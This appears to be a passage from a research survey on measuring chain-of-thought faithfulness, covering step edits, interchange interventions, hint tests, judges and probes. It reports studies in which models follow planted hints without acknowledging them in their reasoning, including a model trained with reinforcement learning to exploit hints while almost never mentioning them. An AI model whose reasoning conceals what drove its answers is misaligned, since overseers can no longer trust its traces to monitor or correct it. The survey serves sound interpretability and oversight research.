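*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the edit to change only one claim, make sense in context and not reveal the expected answer. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand how the answer should change. Writing "12 − 5 = 10" would reveal the expected answer, and the model could copy the 10. It also helps to choose an implied answer that the model is unlikely to give for another reason. Changing 12 to 9 would be a poor choice because it implies 4, which already appears in the problem as the number of pencils in a box.

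A single edit can miss a mislabelled step. The model from the theory section that swaps the digits 2 and 3 in its intermediate results writes 13 where it means 12. If the experimenter changes the 13 to 15, the model answers 10 and passes the test. If the 13 is changed to 20 instead, the model treats it as 30 and answers 25 rather than 15. Testing several values makes this kind of mislabelling easier to detect.

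Even a consistent pass is better evidence about the edited trace than about the original. Cox and colleagues' replacement experiment suggests that a model may follow the inserted 15 and answer 10 even if it got its original answer, 7, directly from the question.

### Cutting a `find` output from three dogs to two

The same test works on modules. Suppose a network runs `count(find[dogs])` on an image with three dogs, and `find` gives each dog a high probability. The experimenter sets one of these probabilities to zero, which implies a count of 2. If the network still answers 3, `count` is getting its information from another source, such as image features. An answer of 2 suggests that `count` treats the output of `find` as a set of objects to count. An answer of 0 or 5 would mean that it uses the output differently.

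This edit tests how later modules use the output of `find`, but not what `find` responds to. Suppose `find[dogs]` returns only black dogs whenever the sentence contains "black". If two of the three dogs are black, `find[dogs]` returns only those two in `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. When the experimenter removes one of them, the count falls to 1, as the wording implies, so the mislabelled module passes the test.

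The experimenter can catch it by copying an output from one run to another on the same image. They first run the network on "There are two black dogs" and save the output of `find[dogs]`, then insert that output while the network processes "There are three dogs". If `find` selects every dog for both sentences, the answer remains True. If it selected only the black dogs for the first sentence, the count falls to 2 and the answer becomes False.

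### Rubrics, checklists and code

Most written reasoning does not imply a single answer, so *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into an answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false and adding up the points. The other three tasks are checking a claim through yes-or-no questions, checking a statement against a table by writing a database query, and predicting a Python function's output by writing down the value of each variable.

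The researchers edited these steps and asked for a new answer. The table gives averages over the 12 models they tested, which had 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

| Task | Answer fits the model's own steps (%) | Answer fits the edited steps (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading with a rubric | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Checking claims | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Checking tables | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Predicting code output | 46 | 30 | 23 |

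Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first column to the last, and conclude that models treat the steps as helpful context but do not reliably base their answers on them. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the last column requires the model to be right twice. A model that always used the rubric but added up the points correctly only 80 percent of the time would score 80, 80 and 64 if its errors were independent. Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. The difference between them is small for rubrics, reversed for tables, and about 15 points for claims and code.

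In the code task, the largest model did worst after the edit. Qwen3-235B's answers agreed with its own steps 74 percent of the time and with the edited steps 17 percent of the time, while both figures were 26 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. The prompt still contained the function, so a capable model could calculate the output directly. It might have ignored the trace all along, or it might have noticed that the edited trace contradicted the code and sensibly followed the code. Telling Qwen3-8B that someone might have altered the steps, and that it should trust them anyway, did not improve its score on this task, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

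Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which matters to anyone hoping to fix a decision by correcting a step. But the two kinds of edit were tested on different examples, and the examples that needed correcting were probably harder, because the model had made mistakes on all of them.

When the model had to pass the steps to an external program that applied the rule, the drop shrank to less than 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original drop came from difficulty in applying the rule. However, the program receives only the steps, so the model can no longer bypass them. The improvement therefore does not show whether the original drop came from difficulty in applying the rule or from the bypass, but using an external program is a practical remedy for both.

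Training can partly enforce this match. The researchers trained models to prefer responses that followed an edited step over responses that kept the old answer. For Qwen3-8B, the share of cases that passed both checks rose from 52 to 73 percent on rubrics and from 30 to 37 percent on code. On claims, the share fell from 31 to 29 percent, even though accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent and consistency with the model's own steps rose from 72 to 93 percent. An experimenter who checked only consistency on claims would have recorded a large improvement. Because this training rewards a model for following edited text, a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model relies more on the steps it writes itself.

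### Swapping values between two runs

Copying the output of `find` from one sentence to another is an interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this as fixing a variable to the value it would have had with a different input. Researchers can use it on any part of a network, including activations that don't correspond to any written step.

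Suppose a network solves pencil problems without writing out any steps, and a researcher suspects that one group of its activations holds the product. The researcher runs the network on two problems.

| | Problem | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 × 4 − 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Source | 3 × 5 − 2 | 15 | 13 |

The researcher then reruns the base problem, replacing that group of activations with its values from the source problem. If the group holds the product, the network should calculate 15 − 5 and answer 10. An answer of 7 suggests the group has no effect on the output. An answer of 13 suggests it carries the source's final answer, or everything about the source problem, rather than just the product.

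Causal abstraction generalises this comparison. A researcher proposes an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on a variable has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. In practice, researchers usually test only swaps between real inputs and report the success rate:

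```
interchange intervention accuracy =

    swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output
    ----------------------------------------------------------
                        all swaps tested
```

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two pairs of objects. The pairs match if both contain identical objects or both contain different ones, and the task is to determine whether they match. An obvious algorithm first decides "same" or "different" for each pair, then compares the two decisions. In a small network they built by hand, each object is a number. One unit outputs the first number minus the second if the result is positive, and otherwise 0. Another unit does the same with the second number minus the first. Both units output 0 exactly when the objects are the same, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first decision.

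Trained networks are seldom organized this neatly. When Geiger and colleagues looked for the same algorithm in a network trained on this task, they found no separate groups of units that matched the algorithm's variables. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a direction involving many units. The comparison can also be used in training, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), where Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks to match the algorithm's output after a swap.

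Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied swaps to written reasoning. Their problems consist of facts about invented names, and to answer each question a model must follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down every name it reaches. For each step, they made a second version of the problem with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name and the problem had a different, known answer. They then copied the activations at that name from the second run into the first, without changing the written text. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B then gave the second version's answer.

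| What the experimenters changed | Implied answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The name in the written text | 88.2 |
| Activations at the fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Activations at the name in the written step | 76.9 |
| Activations at a random position | 11.3 |
| Activations after the model had given its answer | 0 |

So in most cases, the answer depended on the name in the step, as the step implied. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also conclude from the difference between 88.2 and 76.9 percent that text edits overstate this dependence. The swap itself could explain much of the difference, because it replaces activations in one layer and leaves the original name in the text, where the model can still read it through earlier layers. It also transfers only part of a name when the two names differ in length. Even swapping the underlying fact worked less often than editing the text.

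For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the swap produced the implied answer in 54.8 percent of cases overall. The rate fell from 68.4 percent for chains of two facts to 29.7 percent for chains of six, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75 and 79 percent at every length. These rates may not hold for ordinary questions, because the task is to look up invented names, and a model has little opportunity to bypass the reasoning steps by using knowledge from training.

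### When a flexible mapping fits everything

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could locate the step because it was in the text. When researchers do not know which activations hold a variable, they train a mapping to find them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

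The proof assumes that each layer retains all the information about the input and that, for any output, each layer has some activations that produce it. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the activations, run the proposed algorithm itself, and choose new activations that make the network give the desired output. Every swap therefore succeeds, whether or not the network runs the algorithm.

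This also happened in practice. In one task, a language model must complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to decide which one comes next. Sutter and colleagues used a complex mapping and reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

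One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest model in that experiment, simple mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task. Geiger and colleagues add that they know of no pretrained language model that demonstrably requires a non-linear mapping for such a variable. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. If they do, allowing only simple mappings would miss variables the network uses.

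Another reply is that a genuine match should extend to new cases. Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers should choose mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in its training data. Only the second test distinguished the spurious match from a useful explanation, so researchers have to choose test cases that differ from the training cases in ways that matter.

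Simple mappings can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a nearly rotational mapping under which changing the subject of a sentence from "man" to "woman" made a model give "are" a higher probability than "is". English has no such rule, and the model does not follow one. The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes plural verbs more likely. The mapping connects them, so swapping values along the first direction moves the activation along the second.

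To calculate 27 + 64, a model might store whether the units digits produce a carry. Researchers found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to do this, since replacing its value with the value from a sum without a carry could change the answer from 91 to 81. But the feature wasn't necessary for correct answers. When they removed it altogether, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, about the same as after removing random directions.

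Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues had already described false matches that use directions with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that genuine representations can also overlap with such directions, so a match that uses them isn't necessarily false. Removing the feature provides separate evidence, but it isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

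This problem arises from searching for a variable. Someone who changes a written 12 to 15, or edits the output of a named module, has no mapping to adjust, because the step's location and expected effect are fixed before the experiment.

### Changing the question instead

An experimenter can also make a counterfactual edit, which changes or adds a detail in the question rather than in the trace. If the answer changes, the trace should show that the detail mattered. Suppose a model recommends one of two job applicants and writes that it chose the more experienced one. If swapping only their names reverses the recommendation, the names influenced the model and the trace left this out.

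*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts that influenced a model's answer with those its explanation implies were influential. A second language model writes realistic variants of a question with one concept changed, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answers. On a test for social bias, some explanations concealed the influence of bias, and on medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

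Counterfactual edits to the input can reveal causes that an explanation omits and stated causes that had no effect, but they don't show what role the written steps played. The model may have used the applicants' experience to reach its answer before writing anything, so a sentence can name the right cause without affecting the answer.

Simulatability is how well someone who has read a trace can predict the model's behaviour. A reader who sees "3 boxes of 4 make 12" and "12 − 5 = 7" would predict that the model answers 19 when there are 6 boxes. A correct prediction is weak evidence about the trace, because the reader could have solved the new problem without it. A stronger test compares predictions made with and without the trace on questions that the model gets wrong. For example, a trace showing that the model added 3 and 4 instead of multiplying them would help a reader predict its next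 mistake.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour on related inputs. A model that says it would refuse one request but not another, for example, should refuse only the first. Such training could make behaviour easier to predict, but a description can be accurate without having caused the behaviour it describes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also point out, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, that a trace that lets a reader predict the answer may fail to mention a cue in the prompt that influenced the answer.

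### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The hint test uses a counterfactual edit to look for such cues. The experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the experimenter checks whether its chain-of-thought acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that biased prompts changed models' answers even though the models' reasoning didn't mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, which was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that led a model to exploit hints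 more, and the model mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the cases where it had changed their answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress this information, but final answers may also leave it out because they are shorter.

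The hint test detects omissions, which are a different failure from idle or mislabelled steps. Suppose a hint leads a model to look for arguments for B, and the model writes three, all of which affect its answer in the way their wording implies. Each step would pass an implied-answer test, but the trace still omits why the model considered those arguments and not others. A model could also acknowledge the hint and then write several idle sentences. A hint test therefore provides little information about the steps that are present.

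Zaman and Srivastava examined what those steps do. They gave three small models three types of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. When the answer switched, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80 percent of cases. They then applied two tests from earlier sections to these traces. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and up to 60 percent in one. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the answers that the second test could cover changed when the information in at least one of their steps was erased.

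The study used causal mediation analysis to test whether a hint acted through the reasoning or directly on the answer. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer.

```
direct effect   = p(question with hint, original reasoning)
                − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question without hint, reasoning written with hint)
                − p(question without hint, original reasoning)
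```

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.1 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.4. The hint therefore affects the answer more through the reasoning than directly, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

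For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger for metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares. A hint can therefore act through the written reasoning without being mentioned there, so reasoning that omits the hint is not necessarily post-hoc. The experiment cannot show that the model used each step as worded, and part of the effect may come from models' tendency to follow inserted arguments.

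Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions occur because a short explanation cannot include everything. They generated several traces per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate with 16 traces approached 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. Generating more traces made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints.

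This is weaker evidence than the mediation analysis, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces, whatever the cause. If each trace had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89 percent of the time. A per-trace chance close to zero would produce the nearly flat results for the other hints. An auditor usually reads a single trace, so the rate for one trace matters more.

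### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment

A person or program also has to judge whether a trace acknowledges the hint. Suppose a model writes "The professor suggests B, but I will check this myself" and then chooses B for other stated reasons. A text search for the hint would count this as an acknowledgment, but a judge who requires the trace to say that the hint influenced the answer would not.

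*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, also by Young, applies three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the answer. A text search counted 74.4 percent as faithful. The figure rose to 82.6 percent when a panel of three language models also examined the cases the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7 percent as faithful.

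| Type of hint or model | Search plus panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that flatter or defer to someone's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Hints about how a grader scores answers | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all hints | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, all hints | 71.9 | 81.0 |

For hints based on someone's opinion, the search and panel accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that they rejected. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the search and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third when Claude was the classifier. The range of 39.7 to 89.9 percent in Young's other study comes from Claude's judgments. With the search and panel, it would have been 37.1 to 98.9 percent.

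Zaman and Srivastava's judge had similar difficulties. It agreed with their own labels 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the acknowledgments it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the deletion and erasure tests using only traces that contained no words from the hint, their conclusions did not change.

Even a perfect judge of the text could tell only whether the trace presents the hint as a reason. To test whether the hint influenced the answer through the sentence that mentions it, an experimenter would have to change that sentence and see whether the answer changes as the new wording implies.

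## Testing the tests

Different tests often give different results on the same trace, and for an ordinary trace nobody knows which result is right. Researchers can check a test only on traces whose status they already know, either because they set it themselves or because people have labelled the traces. A test that does well on these traces detects whatever the labels record, which may be idle steps, mislabelled steps, invalid steps, or steps that merely read badly.

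### Same answer, different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create explanations of known status by editing the facts a model works from. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of the model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that Rihanna is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" describes the first copy's reason, and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" does not. A good faithfulness metric, applied to the first copy, should therefore give the first explanation the higher score. The share of cases in which it does so is the metric's causal diagnosticity:

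```
                 pairs in which the matching explanation scores higher
diagnosticity =  -----------------------------------------------------
                                     all pairs
```

A metric that gave random scores would reach 0.5. Both explanations support the same answer and differ only in whether they give the model's actual reason, so this tests meaning.

One of the four tasks closely resembles the problem with `find`. It uses a model edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. Asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, the model should still answer 2, which is correct, but by counting the countertop and the kiwifruit. An explanation that lists the grape and the kiwifruit is valid, but it does not describe what this model counted.

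The table shows the diagnosticity of five metrics for written reasoning, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. CC-SHAP, a method by Parcalabescu and Frank, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how well the two sets of estimates agree.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
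| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

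The filler-token metric scored highest of all on fact-checking with Qwen and lowest of all on the same task with Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. It beat chance by a statistically significant margin in 5 of 8 cases, but its scores in those cases were only 0.561 to 0.609. On multi-hop reasoning, where a question requires several facts, no metric did significantly better than chance. That task had only 200 questions, so a metric would have needed to score about 0.57 to reach significance.

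The filler-token score may vary so much because of how it is calculated. It is the model's confidence in "no" with the explanation, minus its confidence when a row of dots replaces the explanation. The second number is nearly the same for both explanations, so the score is higher for whichever explanation makes the model more confident. In the main experiments, the edited fact is in the prompt. One model may be more confident when the explanation repeats that Rihanna is a researcher, while another may be more confident when it gives a second reason to answer "no", even one that contradicts the first.

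Zaman and Srivastava also repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, an editing method that changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. On fact-checking with Qwen, the score for filler tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and the score for early answering from 0.752 to 0.484. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task and conclude that the choice of method matters little. But that correlation comes largely from two metrics for explanations written after the answer, which scored close to zero with both methods. Among the remaining metrics, the correlation is negative.

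A metric can score close to zero without often choosing the wrong explanation, because a tie counts as a failure. Yes-or-no versions of the metrics usually give both explanations the same result, which is why the yes-or-no version of filler tokens scored only 0.008 on fact-checking with Qwen. Zaman and Srivastava recommend metrics that measure changes in confidence, which rarely produce ties.

The results also depend on whether the edits worked. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with one of two countries. One copy of the model keeps the true capitals, while the other has a different capital for half of the countries, so it should rely on Paris being a city in France instead. The researchers measured which explanation each edited model assigned a higher probability. It was almost always the matching one on fact-checking, but on analogies it matched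 in fewer than half of the pairs. The models probably still relied on the well-known capitals, which would make many of the labels wrong. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.318 and 0.939 on this task are therefore weak evidence of how well it works.

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so neither had produced the model's answer. The unfaithful explanation was therefore not a mislabelled step in the full sense, even where the edits worked.

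### Labels from human readers

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead asked two experts to label ordinary traces. The benchmark contains more than 1,000 traces from four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. The experts labelled more than 300 traces as unfaithful. They classified about 42 percent of these as post-hoc reasoning and 58 percent as "spurious reasoning chains", in which the steps do not properly connect the question to the answer.

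The annotators read the question, the trace and the final answer. They did not edit the steps or look inside the model, so they had to rely on signs in the text, such as a skipped step or one-sided treatment of the options. In one example, a model writes that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that the word did not originally stand for anything. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. Another reader might think the conclusion follows well enough, and neither reading shows whether the model used the Greek origin to reach it.

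Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking applies to these labels. Sun and colleagues decided against human ratings in their study for the same reason. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they use visible signs as a substitute for the model's real reasoning, and plan to test how well the two correspond. The annotators agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded unresolved cases.

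The labels also combine several failures. Skipping an essential step does not show that the steps a trace includes had no effect on the answer. A trace with an irrelevant step may still have produced the answer through its other steps. A detector that matches the labels therefore detects a mixture of omissions, invalid steps and apparent post-hoc reasoning.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors with the labels. A language model that judged the faithfulness of the whole trace achieved the highest F1 in 13 of 16 combinations of model and subject. This is partly because their prompt for a judge model uses the same two categories as the annotators' instructions, with similar definitions, and the judge reads the same text as the annotators. The judge and the annotators would therefore agree to some extent even if neither could tell how the model had reached its answer.

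### A step-removal score that points the wrong way

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined these labels more closely. One of the benchmark's metrics removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes:

```
score = average over all steps i of

        | P(answer | full trace) − P(answer | trace without step i) |
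```

A high score should indicate a faithful trace, one whose answer depends on its steps. Angdembay and colleagues measured how well the score separated faithful from unfaithful traces by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random faithful trace scores higher than a random unfaithful one. The AUROC was 0.349 overall and 0.333 among correct answers. The unfaithful trace therefore scored higher in about two-thirds of such pairs, which is worse than guessing.

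They attribute this to rederivation. A model that has solved a problem can often work out the answer again when a step is missing, while one that could not have solved it may need every line of its written justification to keep giving the same answer. Suppose two models write the same two steps for the pencil problem, and only the first could have solved it alone.

| | P(7), full trace | P(7), first step removed | P(7), second step removed | Score |
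|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that can solve the problem | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Model that cannot | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

These numbers are invented, but the benchmark's averages follow the same pattern. Correct answers had a mean score of 0.230 when their traces were faithful and 0.405 when their traces were post-hoc. Rederivation is a case of overdetermination, in which a backup route hides a step's contribution.

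To check this without human labels, Angdembay and colleagues collected traces in which a hint had apparently changed the answer. They first asked a model each question without a hint. If it answered wrongly, they asked again and suggested the correct option, saying they were not sure. They kept the second trace if the model switched to the correct option without mentioning the hint, and compared these traces with ordinary correct solutions. The step-removal score again ranked the two groups in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

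The researchers point out that this result supports rederivation but is not fully independent evidence. The ordinary solutions all came from problems that the model had solved without help, so deleting a step was likely to have little effect. The hint traces came from problems that the model had answered wrongly at least once. Answers varied from run to run, and Llama solved 59 percent of these problems in a further attempt without the hint. Some of the answers that seemed to follow the hint may therefore have been the model's own.

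The inversion is also consistent with the score measuring dependence. In the invented example, the second model needs its written steps to keep answering 7, and the score correctly reflects this. An annotator might still call the trace post-hoc because the model settled on 7 before it wrote anything. The score measures what happens to the answer when a step is missing, while the label describes where the answer came from. An auditor who used the score to find post-hoc reasoning would usually look at the wrong traces.

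Angdembay and colleagues cite similar results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who built traces of known status and found that step-editing metrics could score below chance.

### Correct answers and incorrect ones

In the data Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 233 of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful (69 percent) led to an incorrect answer. A detector could therefore do fairly well by recognising wrong answers. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any metric they tested. To remove this advantage, they scored the metrics separately on traces with correct and incorrect answers. In the table below, 0.5 is guessing and higher numbers mean better detection of unfaithful traces.

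| Signal | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Steps that earlier text does not support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The judge's figures cover 1,303 traces from all four models. The other figures cover the 633 traces from Llama and Qwen for which every signal was available.

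On incorrect answers, none of the metric-based signals, including two further measures and the step-removal score with its direction reversed, did detectably better than chance. The confidence intervals extend to about 0.6, so the signals could still be modestly better than chance. On correct answers, some signals worked moderately well, but for reasons that may have little to do with faithfulness. The second signal in the table counts steps that a small language model could not derive from the question and the preceding steps. Longer traces contain more such steps, and counting all the steps worked almost as well. The signal disappeared when the count was divided by trace length.

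The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do better. The judge received the question and the trace but not the correct answer. It was the only one of these detectors to beat the wrong-answer baseline. On incorrect answers it stayed above chance, with an overall AUROC of 0.679, slightly higher than its result for any single model (0.60 to 0.66).

Its success also varied by subject. It scored 0.880 on incorrect algebra answers, but between 0.60 and 0.64 on incorrect answers about logic, biology and common misconceptions. A judge can check algebra line by line, but in the other subjects an honest mistake may look the same as a justification written after the fact.

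All the human labels behind these results come from one benchmark, and the annotators probably knew which answers were correct. If they looked harder for flaws in traces with wrong answers, that would help explain why so many unfaithful labels fall on incorrect answers. Angdembay and colleagues found the same difference between correct and incorrect answers using the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label, but that label comes from the same annotation effort, so it may share the bias.

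Shen and colleagues also revised the labels. The share of unfaithful traces with incorrect answers rose from 52 percent in the counts they originally published to 69 percent in the later release. The number of post-hoc traces with correct answers fell from 185 to 107, even though the total number of labelled traces grew. The earlier labels are no longer available, so nobody can check whether the metrics would have behaved the same way with them. The benchmark's documentation also swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers until its maintainers fixed the error in July 2026, so a researcher who relied on the documentation before then would have reversed the two groups.

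### Judges and planted errors

Another way to test a judge is to insert an error at a known place. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step from the middle of each with an illogical version. They then asked three models whether that step followed from the steps before it, and separately asked them to find the illogical step in the full solution.

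| Judge | Caught the illogical step (%) | Rejected a sound step (%) | Found its exact position (%) | Reported an error in a sound solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | about 60 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The judges did well when they were given the step to check. When they had to search a whole solution, they missed the error's exact position in about a third or more of cases and reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of solutions that had none. An engineer who used a judge to decide which step to repair would often repair the wrong one.

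Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate from 0 to 4 how complete the reasoning was. Even when 70 percent of the steps in the middle section were missing, the average rating stayed around 3. A fluent solution with large gaps could therefore still look complete to these judges.

The paper calls an illogical step "causally unfaithful", but its labels record whether each step is valid. The researchers inserted each error after another model had written the solution, so the error didn't affect how that model reached its answer. A judge could get a perfect score on this benchmark and still reject the pencil trace, in which a model wrote 15, used 15 and answered 10, even though that trace accurately reports what the model did. The judge could also approve a valid account of schoolbook addition from a model that had used a lookup table.

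### Probes trained on labelled traces

A probe can use information that does not appear in the text. Angdembay and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the end of each trace, using the human labels. For Llama's incorrect answers, where no text-based metric beat chance, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.67 on held-out traces. For Qwen, a probe worked on correct answers instead, with an AUROC of 0.70. The probes did not transfer between correct and incorrect answers.

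Some of these samples are very small. The Llama data include only 26 correct answers with a post-hoc label, so not finding a signal there is weak evidence that none exists. On Llama's 144 incorrect answers, the probe and the judge gave almost unrelated scores (a correlation of 0.05), and combining them raised the judge's AUROC from 0.599 to 0.699. The probe therefore seems to add information that the judge did not get from the text, though it is unknown what that information represents.

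Human labels are expensive, so researchers often train detectors on traces they create themselves. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven models the correct answer to a mathematics problem and asked for convincing reasoning that led to it. Probes could distinguish these traces from ordinary solutions in all seven models, with an AUROC as high as 0.81 on new traces. But the probes did no better than chance on the human labels, which were tested with two of the models. The probes may have learned to recognise reasoning written on request, which may differ from post-hoc reasoning that arises unprompted.

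Probes trained on the hint traces transferred somewhat better. In Llama, probes trained on mathematics reached an AUROC of 0.616, averaged across layers, at separating faithful from unfaithful traces among incorrect answers. They did not transfer significantly to correct answers, which is odd because every hint trace ended in a correct answer. In Qwen, probes trained on mathematics did not transfer at all, and those trained on logic problems transferred weakly. A detector's score on traces made for its training is therefore poor evidence that it will work on ordinary traces.

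In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) also used hints, but set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, which reduces the risk that an answer changes by chance between runs. They called a trace motivated if the model switched to the suggested option because of the hint, and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. They excluded traces that explicitly mentioned the hint.

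Before a model wrote any reasoning, their probes separated these two groups about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full trace, and by the end of the reasoning the probes did better. A second set of probes, also applied before the reasoning began, distinguished the motivated traces from all the others, including those where the model would resist the hint, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82.

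In one experiment, a probe predicted which option the hint had suggested. Its accuracy was 99 percent at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, fell to near the 25 percent expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95 percent at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. They leave open whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

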